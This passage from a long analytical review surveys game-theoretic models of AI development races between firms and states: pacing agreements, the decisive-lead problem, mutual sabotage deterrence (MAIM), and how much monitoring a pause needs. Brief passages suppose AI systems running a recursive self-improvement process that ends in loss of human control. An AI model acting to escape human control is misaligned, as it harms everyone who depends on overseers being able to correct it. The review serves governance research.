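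Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader paces at speed ½ while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Waiting is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the follower then paces, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. Racing at once is worth 0.345, so the leader's willingness to wait depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

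Whether the leader waits also depends on the size of its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader waits if its lead is below about 0.29, which is five months of full-speed development if racing profits double annually. A leader further ahead would race forever. If the hazard is above 1.0, a leader at the threshold waits however far ahead it is.

Timing also matters, because firms that are already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they don't grow but are still exposed to disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, which means a pause of at most 0.12 units of time, or roughly two months on the same conversion. If they are further above it, they both race. Two firms that would have kept an agreement made early may therefore refuse the same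 agreement later, even though the danger is just as great.

### Safety progress, patience and cooperation that isn't safe

Faster safety progress favors pacing. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. If racing profits double every year, the new cutoffs correspond to annual risks of about 7 and 13 percent. Racing is less dangerous when safety is close behind, which favors racing, but a firm also gains less from racing when the safe speed is nearly full speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong. Safety research alone can't be relied on to end the race, though. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

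Patience favors pacing when the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe. At middling risk, if the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is less than α, both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own is coming and because any departure from the pattern triggers a permanent race. Both firms therefore want to keep the agreement, even though it pushes the frontier past the safety threshold.

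Fudenberg and Koh find a limit on how dangerous any equilibrium can be. A firm that pauses can count on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff, which rules out any equilibrium so risky that the firm would get less. The resulting cap on the probability of disaster holds only when safety advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate exceeds α, so it doesn't apply to the example with g = ½.

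### When rivals hide their best models

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In the last part of the paper, each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed lag before deploying it. The rival can't see the model until it is deployed, and the model doesn't affect profits or risk before then.

A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival can't develop faster than speed 1, so it never closes the gap if the cheat keeps racing. The cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes, and a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

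With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a constant hazard, the formulas give the following longest lags at which pacing survives.

| Hazard | Longest lag, discount rate 3 | Longest lag, discount rate 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No lag | No lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

If profits double every year under racing, the lags in the middle column are about six weeks at a hazard of 0.6 and ten and a half months at 0.9. Firms that are only just willing to pace need to see each other's internal progress almost as it happens, while patient firms can tolerate more secrecy. At high risk the lag does not matter, because pacing is the best response to a pacing rival even if nobody ever detects a violation. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk when both firms start level.

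Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company. This is probably their most useful result for an actual agreement, because two firms could shorten the lag without changing anyone's view of the risk.

### How far the results carry over

The assumption that both firms know the hazard is the one most likely to fail. If one firm believes it is 0.9 and the other 0.3, the second prefers a race to permanent pacing, and the threat of a race will not deter it. The firms must also know where the safety threshold is, and nobody can currently measure that for frontier AI. A firm could honestly think it was pacing while its rival saw a violation, and under a grim trigger a single such mistake would start a permanent race.

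The two firms are also identical except for their starting capabilities. A follower with less computing power might never catch up with a leader that holds back, which would remove the leader's reason for waiting. If there were a third firm, two could keep their agreement and still face a race against the third.

Leaving out development costs has the opposite effect, making the model too pessimistic. It assumes racing is free, whereas real firms would save a great deal of money by slowing down. In Gan's example, those savings account for 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, so including them could make firms willing to pace at lower levels of risk.

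## Fear of a decisive lead, and why restraint is hardest near the end

The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the others could still catch up, and they can't once the cheat has a decisive lead. The models of repeated play mostly leave this out, because in them a cheat gains for a while and then races the others on equal terms.

### A bigger prize and a shorter future

In the running example, a party that races alone earns T = 3.2, and it complies as long as its discount factor is at least 0.32. Suppose racing alone instead pays 10, with C = 2.5 and R = 1.0 as before. The required discount factor becomes

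(10 − 2.5) / (10 − 1) = 0.83.

A company that discounts a payoff by half for each year of delay would previously have complied even if its rival needed up to 20 months to discover cheating and respond. Now it would comply only if the rival could do so within about three months.

The parties also become more sensitive to the chance that the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a chance h that the game ends after each period, restraint requires 0.9(1 − h) to be at least 0.83, so it fails once h exceeds about 7 percent. The limit was 65 percent when T was 3.2.

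This calculation treats the end as an accident, but a decisive lead can come from cheating. Let w be the chance that a secret advance produces such a lead before the rival responds. Keep T at 3.2 for the period of cheating, and let the lead then pay 10 per period forever, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the attempt fails, both sides race forever, which is worth 10. Cheating is then worth

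3.2 + 0.9(100w + 10(1 − w)) = 12.2 + 81w,

while complying is worth 25. Cheating pays once w exceeds about 16 percent.

That chance depends on how close the parties are to the decisive capability. If the capability is years of work away, a secret project will probably come to light first, and w is near zero. If it's one training run away, w may be high even with good monitoring. A pause well short of the decisive capability can keep w low, but under a pacing agreement w rises as capability grows. If both parties expect w to pass 16 percent on a known date, restraint unravels backwards from that date, as it does in a game with a known final period. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model because no lead there ever ends the contest. In a contest that someone can win outright, a pacing agreement needs a stopping point, or a punishment that doesn't depend on catching up.

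### The case that no pause can hold

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a LessWrong post, claims that no rational, self-preserving state can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. It gives four reasons: the game ends, nobody can verify compliance, pausing is a dominated strategy, and uncertainty favors racing.

The post holds that restraint needs a positive probability that play continues forever, which is too strict. A game with a 5 percent chance of ending after each period is certain to end eventually, yet restraint survives in it when T is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. A footnote in the post makes the better point that a party chooses this particular ending. But that choice breaks an agreement only if cheating is likely enough to succeed. The post assumes that a party could cross the decisive threshold in any period, which is plausible only near the end.

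The verification argument concerns AI research programs that look like ordinary product or safety work until they cross the threshold. Secret nuclear programs leak evidence over time, but the post claims that AI programs leak almost none. A reader answered that states could agree not to build giant data centers or the most advanced chip factories. The author agreed that these are easier to check, but replied that the threshold is defined by capability and that a breakthrough might reach it with less computation than expected. This is a real weakness in any limit on compute. Still, an agreement can tolerate some uncertainty about compliance. In the example above, the chance of a successful secret advance must stay below 16 percent.

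The third claim is the weakest. A strategy is dominated if another does better whatever the rival does, and the post doesn't show this. It instead uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a party's payoff and the best it could have gotten. Suppose winning is worth 100, subordination to a rival −100, getting caught −10 and the status quo 0. A party that pauses while its rival cheats may have a regret of 200, while a party that races and gets caught has a regret of only 10, so the rule favors racing.

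If the analysis also includes the possibility that racing kills everyone, valued at −1,000, the worst-case regret from racing rises to 1,000 and the rule favors pausing. The rule's recommendation therefore depends on which disasters the analyst includes. The author concedes in a footnote that the result is contestable if getting caught could mean nuclear war. When the reader objected that the AIs themselves might win, the author replied that this makes the prize a lottery but doesn't change the verification problem. That may be true, but it doesn't fix the regret calculation.

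The post is more convincing on uncertainty, where it argues that a party can safely pause only if it is confident that its rival's chance of cheating is close to zero. In the first section's assurance game, a party could accept a 64 percent chance of cheating. But if being left behind means subordination, so that S falls from 0.6 to −10, the party can accept only about 6 percent.

### Fear of the other side's fear

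A party that needs to be 94 percent sure of its rival also has to consider how sure the rival is of it. Schelling (1958) studied this problem for nuclear war in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He asked whether a small initial probability of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect between two rational players, because each fears what the other fears.

A simple example shows how this could happen with a secret advance. Each of two governments knows there is a 5 percent chance that the other will race, and a 45 percent chance that it will slow down, whatever it expects. In the remaining 50 percent of cases, the other government races only if the risk of being cheated exceeds some limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

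The initial risk of 5 percent is enough to make the most nervous governments race, which raises the risk to 7.5 percent. That makes slightly less nervous governments race too, and the risk settles at 10 percent, double its initial level because of mutual fear.

Now suppose a rival's lead would be so harmful that the limits lie between 0 and 50 percent. Each round of reasoning then adds 5 points to the risk until it reaches 55 percent. Every government that might have been persuaded to slow down now races, even though the chance that a government wants to race regardless is still only 5 percent.

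*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review, quotes Schelling's warning that a great capacity for surprise attack may induce the other side to strike first. Schelling also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing an attack. A state that keeps its AI projects completely secret has the same difficulty proving its restraint.

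In *The strategy of conflict* (1980), Schelling considers how many missiles a country limited by an agreement would have left to retaliate with after a first strike. By this measure, a higher limit can be safer than a lower one, contrary to the usual view. The same could hold for AI. If an agreement cuts permitted compute very deeply, a small hidden project may overtake everyone who complies. A looser limit leaves the compliant parties more capacity to respond, though it may also leave everyone closer to the dangerous capability.

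### Promises that a winner need not keep

Even two states with no doubts about each other's present intentions may fail to agree. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war is costly, under broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. He says rational states may still fail to reach one, mainly because they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or because they can't always commit to keeping a deal.

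Talk alone doesn't solve the information problem. If a state could win concessions just by announcing something, it would do so whether or not it was true, so its rival learns nothing from the announcement. Proving a claim can weaken the state that makes it. Fearon recounts that before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan knew its army was stronger than Russia believed. Explaining how it planned to win could have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have made winning harder. An AI developer faces a similar choice if it has to reveal its methods to prove how far it has gotten.

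The commitment problem is worse when power is about to shift. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a conflict, but fighting would inflict losses of 10 on each side, so its expected value to each is 40. An equal split gives each 50, so both prefer it. But one state is about to gain a decisive lead that would let it take everything with almost no losses. It can promise to keep to the equal split, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the lead.

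The weaker state compares 40 from fighting now with 50 multiplied by the chance that the promise holds. It fights unless it thinks that chance is at least 80 percent. A transfer made in advance wouldn't help much if the winner could later take it back. Both states may end up with 40 when they could have had 50, even though neither is mistaken about anything.

Powell (2006) argues that when states seem unable to divide a prize, the underlying problem is one of commitment. A decisive lead may look like such a prize. If the winner could bind itself to share the benefits of superintelligence, it would matter less who built it first.

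*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument in this way. It estimates that a country that alone develops superintelligence is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive lead, and argues that fear of this could give rivals a self-interested case for attacking first. The post suggests making promises more believable through better lie detection for leaders, or through AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. Lie detection could show only that a leader currently intends to keep a promise. A built-in refusal would be stronger, but rivals would need a way to confirm that it exists and that the owner can't remove it.

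### How likely is a decisive lead?

All of this matters much less if nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish being first from being far ahead. A very advanced system might dominate a rival that had only today's AI, but give little advantage over a rival one or two steps behind. Converting AI into military power could also take time, because military strength depends partly on building large numbers of weapons. Followers can also copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A state that feared domination could also sabotage the leader.

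In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a country might harden its nuclear forces enough to deter an opponent with better AI. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025.

However, a short delay may not stay harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a leader could pull away through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help. If this made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old speed. The dispute depends on how long such an acceleration could last before hitting diminishing returns, and on whether the follower could steal or copy the results in time. Nobody has good evidence on either. This uncertainty is a problem for an agreement because, in the example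 above, even a modest chance of a decisive lead made cheating worthwhile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive lead reduce the temptation to cheat in their model, but don't by themselves make restraint attractive. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 (T), mutual restraint 3 (C), mutual racing 2 (R) and restraint alone 0 (S). The dangers of a race lower R to 1, and doubts about a decisive lead lower T to 3. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a party has no positive reason to hold back. They reach the assurance game described in the first section only after raising C to 5 for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

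Their other argument is that the winner may not control what it builds. If a fast recursion ends in loss of control, no state has a decisive lead. In the earlier example, suppose a controlled lead is worth 100 and loss of control is worth −100. If the winner expects a 20 percent chance of losing control, the value of a lead falls from 100 to 60, and cheating is worthwhile only when w is above about 28 percent. At a 38 percent chance, cheating isn't worthwhile even if the lead is certain.

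But this restrains only a party that believes in the danger and fears it more than defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, as some people in the Cold War preferred death to a communist victory. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

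### Sabotage as a punishment that comes in time

A rival that can't undo a decisive lead may try to prevent one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The threat works even if those rivals are far behind in AI, because damaging a data center is much easier than matching the AI that runs in it.

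The rivals would begin with espionage and then escalate to attacks. Hackers or insiders could secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, the rivals could launch open cyberattacks to disable the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a later step, destroy it with missiles. They could escalate further by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader couldn't easily protect itself. Burying a large data center would make construction take three to five times as long, and the project would still be vulnerable to hacking and disloyal staff.

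Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Their criticism assumes a treaty without verification or enforcement. A slowdown agreement could use sabotage for enforcement, and both sides could use inspections to decide when sabotage was warranted. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting inspections.

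Sabotage has to be reliable for this to work. If a secret project would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of producing a decisive lead, the rival must be able to stop it roughly three times out of four to bring that chance below 16 percent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's projects and disrupt them well enough. It cites earlier sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage such programs, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

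Hendrycks and colleagues add conditions for keeping the standoff peaceful. States should make their escalation ladders known, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. They should also build data centers far from cities, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and not fortify their projects. The precedent for this last condition is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

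### Would anyone dare to carry it out?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development includes any event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Its rival may not be able to tell how capable a system is, particularly if the project is underground or spread across many sites. Bombing a data center to stop a training run would also mean using military force against a normal commercial activity.

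Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. This would be a specific activity, and they expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic of the proposal, thinks it could take only days or weeks, which might not give a government time to notice and act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could then draw an earlier line and enforce it with inspections. An earlier line is sensible, but it is also harder to distinguish from ordinary research that uses AI heavily.

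They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy to reach the opposite conclusion, that China may not dare to sabotage an American AI project if the United States might respond with nuclear weapons. The example therefore can't count fully in favor of MAIM, because a threat vague and frightening enough to protect the power grid could also protect a race to superintelligence.

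Critics (Abecassis, and separately Iskander Rehman and his colleagues) ask why losing a project would deter a state from starting it, since a state that gives up its program voluntarily loses it too. If sabotage only returns a cheating state to where compliance would have left it, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the cheating state would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, and that its rivals could threaten steadily worse measures. Deterrence then depends on that spending and those threats, which brings back the danger of escalation.

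In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the regime to be temporary in any case, because better algorithms and training spread across many locations will gradually reduce the need for large, vulnerable data centers. If developers also defend themselves well against hacking, missiles may become the only credible threat, and a government might fire one at the wrong building. They don't reject sabotage outright, since a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. They think sabotage could allow time for cooperation, unless the hostility it causes makes cooperation impossible.

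Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. Deterring future cheating is harder, because a threat changes behavior only if compliance brings safety. Schelling made this point about nuclear threats, which need an implied promise not to attack an enemy that complies. Covert sabotage makes such a promise hard to trust. If a training run fails for innocent reasons, a state that kept the agreement may still suspect an attack. Its rival may also have actually attacked to get ahead. The most deniable forms of sabotage carry the least risk of immediate war, but they may be the worst way to convince a state that it will be left alone if it slows down.

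## Models of secret defection: how much monitoring an agreement needs

An agreement can deter a secret advance without catching every attempt. Suppose the rival has a chance q of discovering a secret advance while it can still respond, and that it responds by racing. The cheat then gets R with probability q and T otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T,

which simplifies to

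q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, this detection threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, the same as the minimum discount factor in the repeated game.

At this threshold, an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds because an attempt isn't quite worth the risk, so it gives little protection against a rival that tries anyway. A party that misjudges its rival's payoffs is also badly exposed. If racing alone is really worth 5 to the rival, the threshold is 2.5/4, or about 63 percent, and a rival facing monitoring designed for 32 percent has reason to make an attempt that will probably succeed.

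A harsher punishment can replace some of the monitoring. If a party caught cheating loses 1.0 on top of facing a race, the threshold falls to 0.7/3.2, or about 22 percent.

### Gan's game between two countries

Gan asks how much monitoring it takes to reach the threshold, and whether two countries would pay for it. He derives the four payoffs from what each country stands to keep, win and spend. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. The countries split control equally unless one advances unanswered and takes all of it. A catastrophe, which destroys both survival and control, has a probability of 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

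- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, the monitoring may produce a finding, and the compliant country chooses whether to restart or keep waiting.

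It restarts, because R exceeds S, so a cheat that is found in time ends up with 1.0.

### A floor and a ceiling on monitoring

Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret program, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − exp(−mw). For this to reach the detection threshold, m must be at least

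ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The logarithm is 0.383 with these payoffs. If the window is 12 months, the floor is about 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate is enough because monitoring only has to produce a 32 percent chance of a finding within a year.

Gan subtracts 27m from each country's payoff for monitoring, so a country joins only if C − 27m is at least R. This sets the ceiling on m at 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Even at the floor, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

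A shorter window raises the minimum monitoring needed to deter defection, but not the maximum that the countries would accept in order to cooperate. The two are equal at a critical window of 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. If the window is any shorter, deterrence requires more monitoring than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race.

The ceiling also limits how much protection monitoring can give the two countries. With a 12-month window, the most monitoring either country would accept catches a cheat 49 percent of the time. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the ceiling.

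A real regime would watch for several kinds of violation, and a single rate m does not capture the differences between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a rational cheat chooses the violation least likely to be caught. The model should therefore use the rate for the least-watched kind of violation.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the example, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly keeps going, the follower catches up after 12 months. This takes longer than the original lag because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion (knowledge that spreads from the leader), which shrinks as the gap closes. Gan treats the moment the follower catches up as the end of the leader's response window.

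In this model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute is assumed to double every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret program that starts later therefore starts with more compute and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
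|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, when the window reaches its critical length. That is well short of both the 36-month pause in the example and the five years proposed in Plan A.

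This result depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of compute might avoid the problem, since the proof that cooperation must eventually fail requires the follower's research capacity to keep growing. Gan assumes this growth and doesn't analyze what would happen without it.

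The predicted collapse date of month 18.9 may also be too late by the model's own logic. Gan solves the game separately at each review date and always sets the payoff from cooperating, before monitoring costs, at 2.5. If both countries expect the pause to collapse at month 18.9, complying in month 17 is probably worth less than 2.5. Cooperation could then unravel backward from the expected end, as it does in a repeated game with a known final period.

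### Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and safer pauses

This table gives the last month in which cooperation can hold, depending on the cost of monitoring and how long a country needs to restart after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

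With monitoring at its original cost, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months. With monitoring at half that cost and no delay, cooperation lasts until too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before its rival's scheduled restart. At that point the game no longer applies. Cooperation fails from the first day once monitoring costs about 74 percent more than in the example.

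The extra penalty of 1.0 considered earlier would help almost as much as halving the cost. By the same formulas, it would cut the critical window to 4.4 months and sustain cooperation until about month 30. But nobody in Gan's game can impose such a penalty.

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same reduction to the game's 10 percent risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The countries are still better off if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

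### Rivals that are nearly equal

Two countries with similar capabilities have less time to react to each other, though they may seem the most natural partners for a pause. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It then catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, no agreement can start. Halving the cost makes an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

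If the countries are exactly level, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead immediately, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating if any lead is decisive. Otherwise, monitors have as long to detect a secret program as it needs to build a decisive lead. Gan measures that lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, a pause can't start. If a decisive lead is nine months, cooperation holds until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4.

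The main example also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks with compute too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the leader becomes the harder country to deter, and cooperation again ends at month 12.4.

### How much depends on assumed numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The results are therefore best read as showing which quantities matter, not as forecasts of timing such as month 18.9.

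The results are especially sensitive to the assumed risks of catastrophe. Gan's simulation of the same scenario puts the risk at 80 percent for a race that begins at the start of the pause, twice the figure in the game, and at 2.3 percent for a pause. With the simulated figures, racing is at first so dangerous that a leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to a secret advance, so no amount of monitoring deters secret advances. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough that the threat of it can deter them, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

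A milder version of the scenario puts the risk from a race at 28 percent. The threat then works from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement in the main example lasts as long as it does partly because Gan assumed the countries have a moderate fear of catastrophe.

What the follower gains by catching up also matters. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If the follower's goal is to build such AI first, cheating fails even though nobody detects it. The model fits a situation in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either country builds such AI.

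Monitoring is also better in the model than it would be in practice. There are no false alarms, and the cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets that inspections might expose. Detecting cheating in the last week of the window restores the compliant country's position as completely as detecting it in the first week. In reality, a country caught that late would keep much of its progress, which would make cheating more attractive.

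### When the cheat keeps its head start

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow for this. They study agreements that rely on security processors attached to AI chips, which could prove how the chips have been used. In their model, discovery starts an open race in which the cheat may be ahead. Mutual compliance is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the probability of catastrophe and v is the cheat's chance of winning, cheating is worth U(1 − d)v. A country therefore complies as long as

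v < 1 / [U(1 − d)].

With U = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, the limit on v is 74 percent. The 68 percent in Gan's example is the chance that cheating is not detected in time, whereas v depends on how large a lead the cheat builds before detection, even if detection is certain. Immediate detection would leave v near 50 percent, so the agreement can tolerate some delay in detection.

That room depends heavily on the prize. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, and even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Cheating never pays if d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is about 33 percent when U = 1.5. (The paper prints this bound as 1/U, which is correct only when U = 2.)

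Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as less bad than catastrophe would make racing more attractive and lower the limit.

They also compare two ways of using the processors. If the processors only report what the chips are doing, a rival can respond quickly, which keeps v low. But all the compute remains available for forbidden work, so a collapse of the agreement could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. If the chips themselves block forbidden training, ordinary cheating becomes impossible. But a country that got around the block would be racing against rivals whose chips were still blocked. The stricter system could therefore be less stable if countries doubt its security.

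### When a firm must show that it has stopped

Monitoring may also have to prove that a rival is holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and can't restart. A disaster can strike only while the most advanced technology is still advancing, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning profits from what they have built.

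If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends no later than the point where the danger is high enough that a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Before that point, a firm may prefer to continue even if its rival has stopped.

Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The firm that stopped earns less and less as its rival advances, and it remains exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping remains one.

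In the main numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Permanent safety is worth 10 to a firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never finds out is worth 0.74. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival. Because safety is worth so much more than racing, a firm gains by stopping first even when the news travels very slowly, provided the rival will stop once it finds out.

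When news travels faster, each firm is instead tempted to stop second, because the second firm to stop keeps whatever lead it builds before it hears that the other has stopped. The race therefore lasts somewhat longer than it would under perfect transparency. If news is fast enough, the overshoot is small, because a firm wouldn't risk disaster for long to gain a tiny lead. Keeping the newest AI systems internal would presumably lengthen the delay in news, and it also makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's other model.

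### Why better transparency can first hurt

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability the firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can coordinate by both stopping on an agreed date, or by having one stop first and wait for the other to follow. The table gives the trust needed for each approach, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for the same example.

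| Average delay of news (units of time) | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 13% |

These thresholds define three zones of trust. With a delay of 2 units and trust below 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever, because neither would stop first. Above 17 percent, a firm would stop first rather than join an endless race. Two rational firms might still never stop, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the probability that they never stop is at most about 4 percent.

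As news of a rival's actions travels faster, stopping first requires less trust, because a rational rival follows sooner. But stopping together requires more trust. When news is slow, a firm that ignores the agreed date and waits for proof that its rival has stopped is exposed to disaster for a long time. Faster news shortens that exposure, so both firms are tempted to wait, and then neither stops.

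At a trust level of about 8 percent, for example, the firms can stop together as long as news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. With a shorter delay, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Both firms then race until disaster, unless the delay is below about 0.56 units, in which case it pays to stop first. A modest improvement in transparency would therefore destroy this agreement, but a large one would make restraint possible again.

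The levels of trust are surprisingly low because the race in the example is so dangerous. If the two racing firms' profits doubled every year, one unit of time would be a little over four months, and the annual risk of disaster would be about 94 percent. With a hazard 40 percent lower and a delay of 2 units, the firms would need trust of about 38 percent before they would stop at all.

The harm from better transparency also depends on two features of the model. The first is that news can only confirm that a firm has stopped, so silence could mean that the rival is still racing or that the news hasn't arrived yet. An inspection system that could show a firm was still training after the agreed date would make it harder for firms to delay stopping without being noticed.

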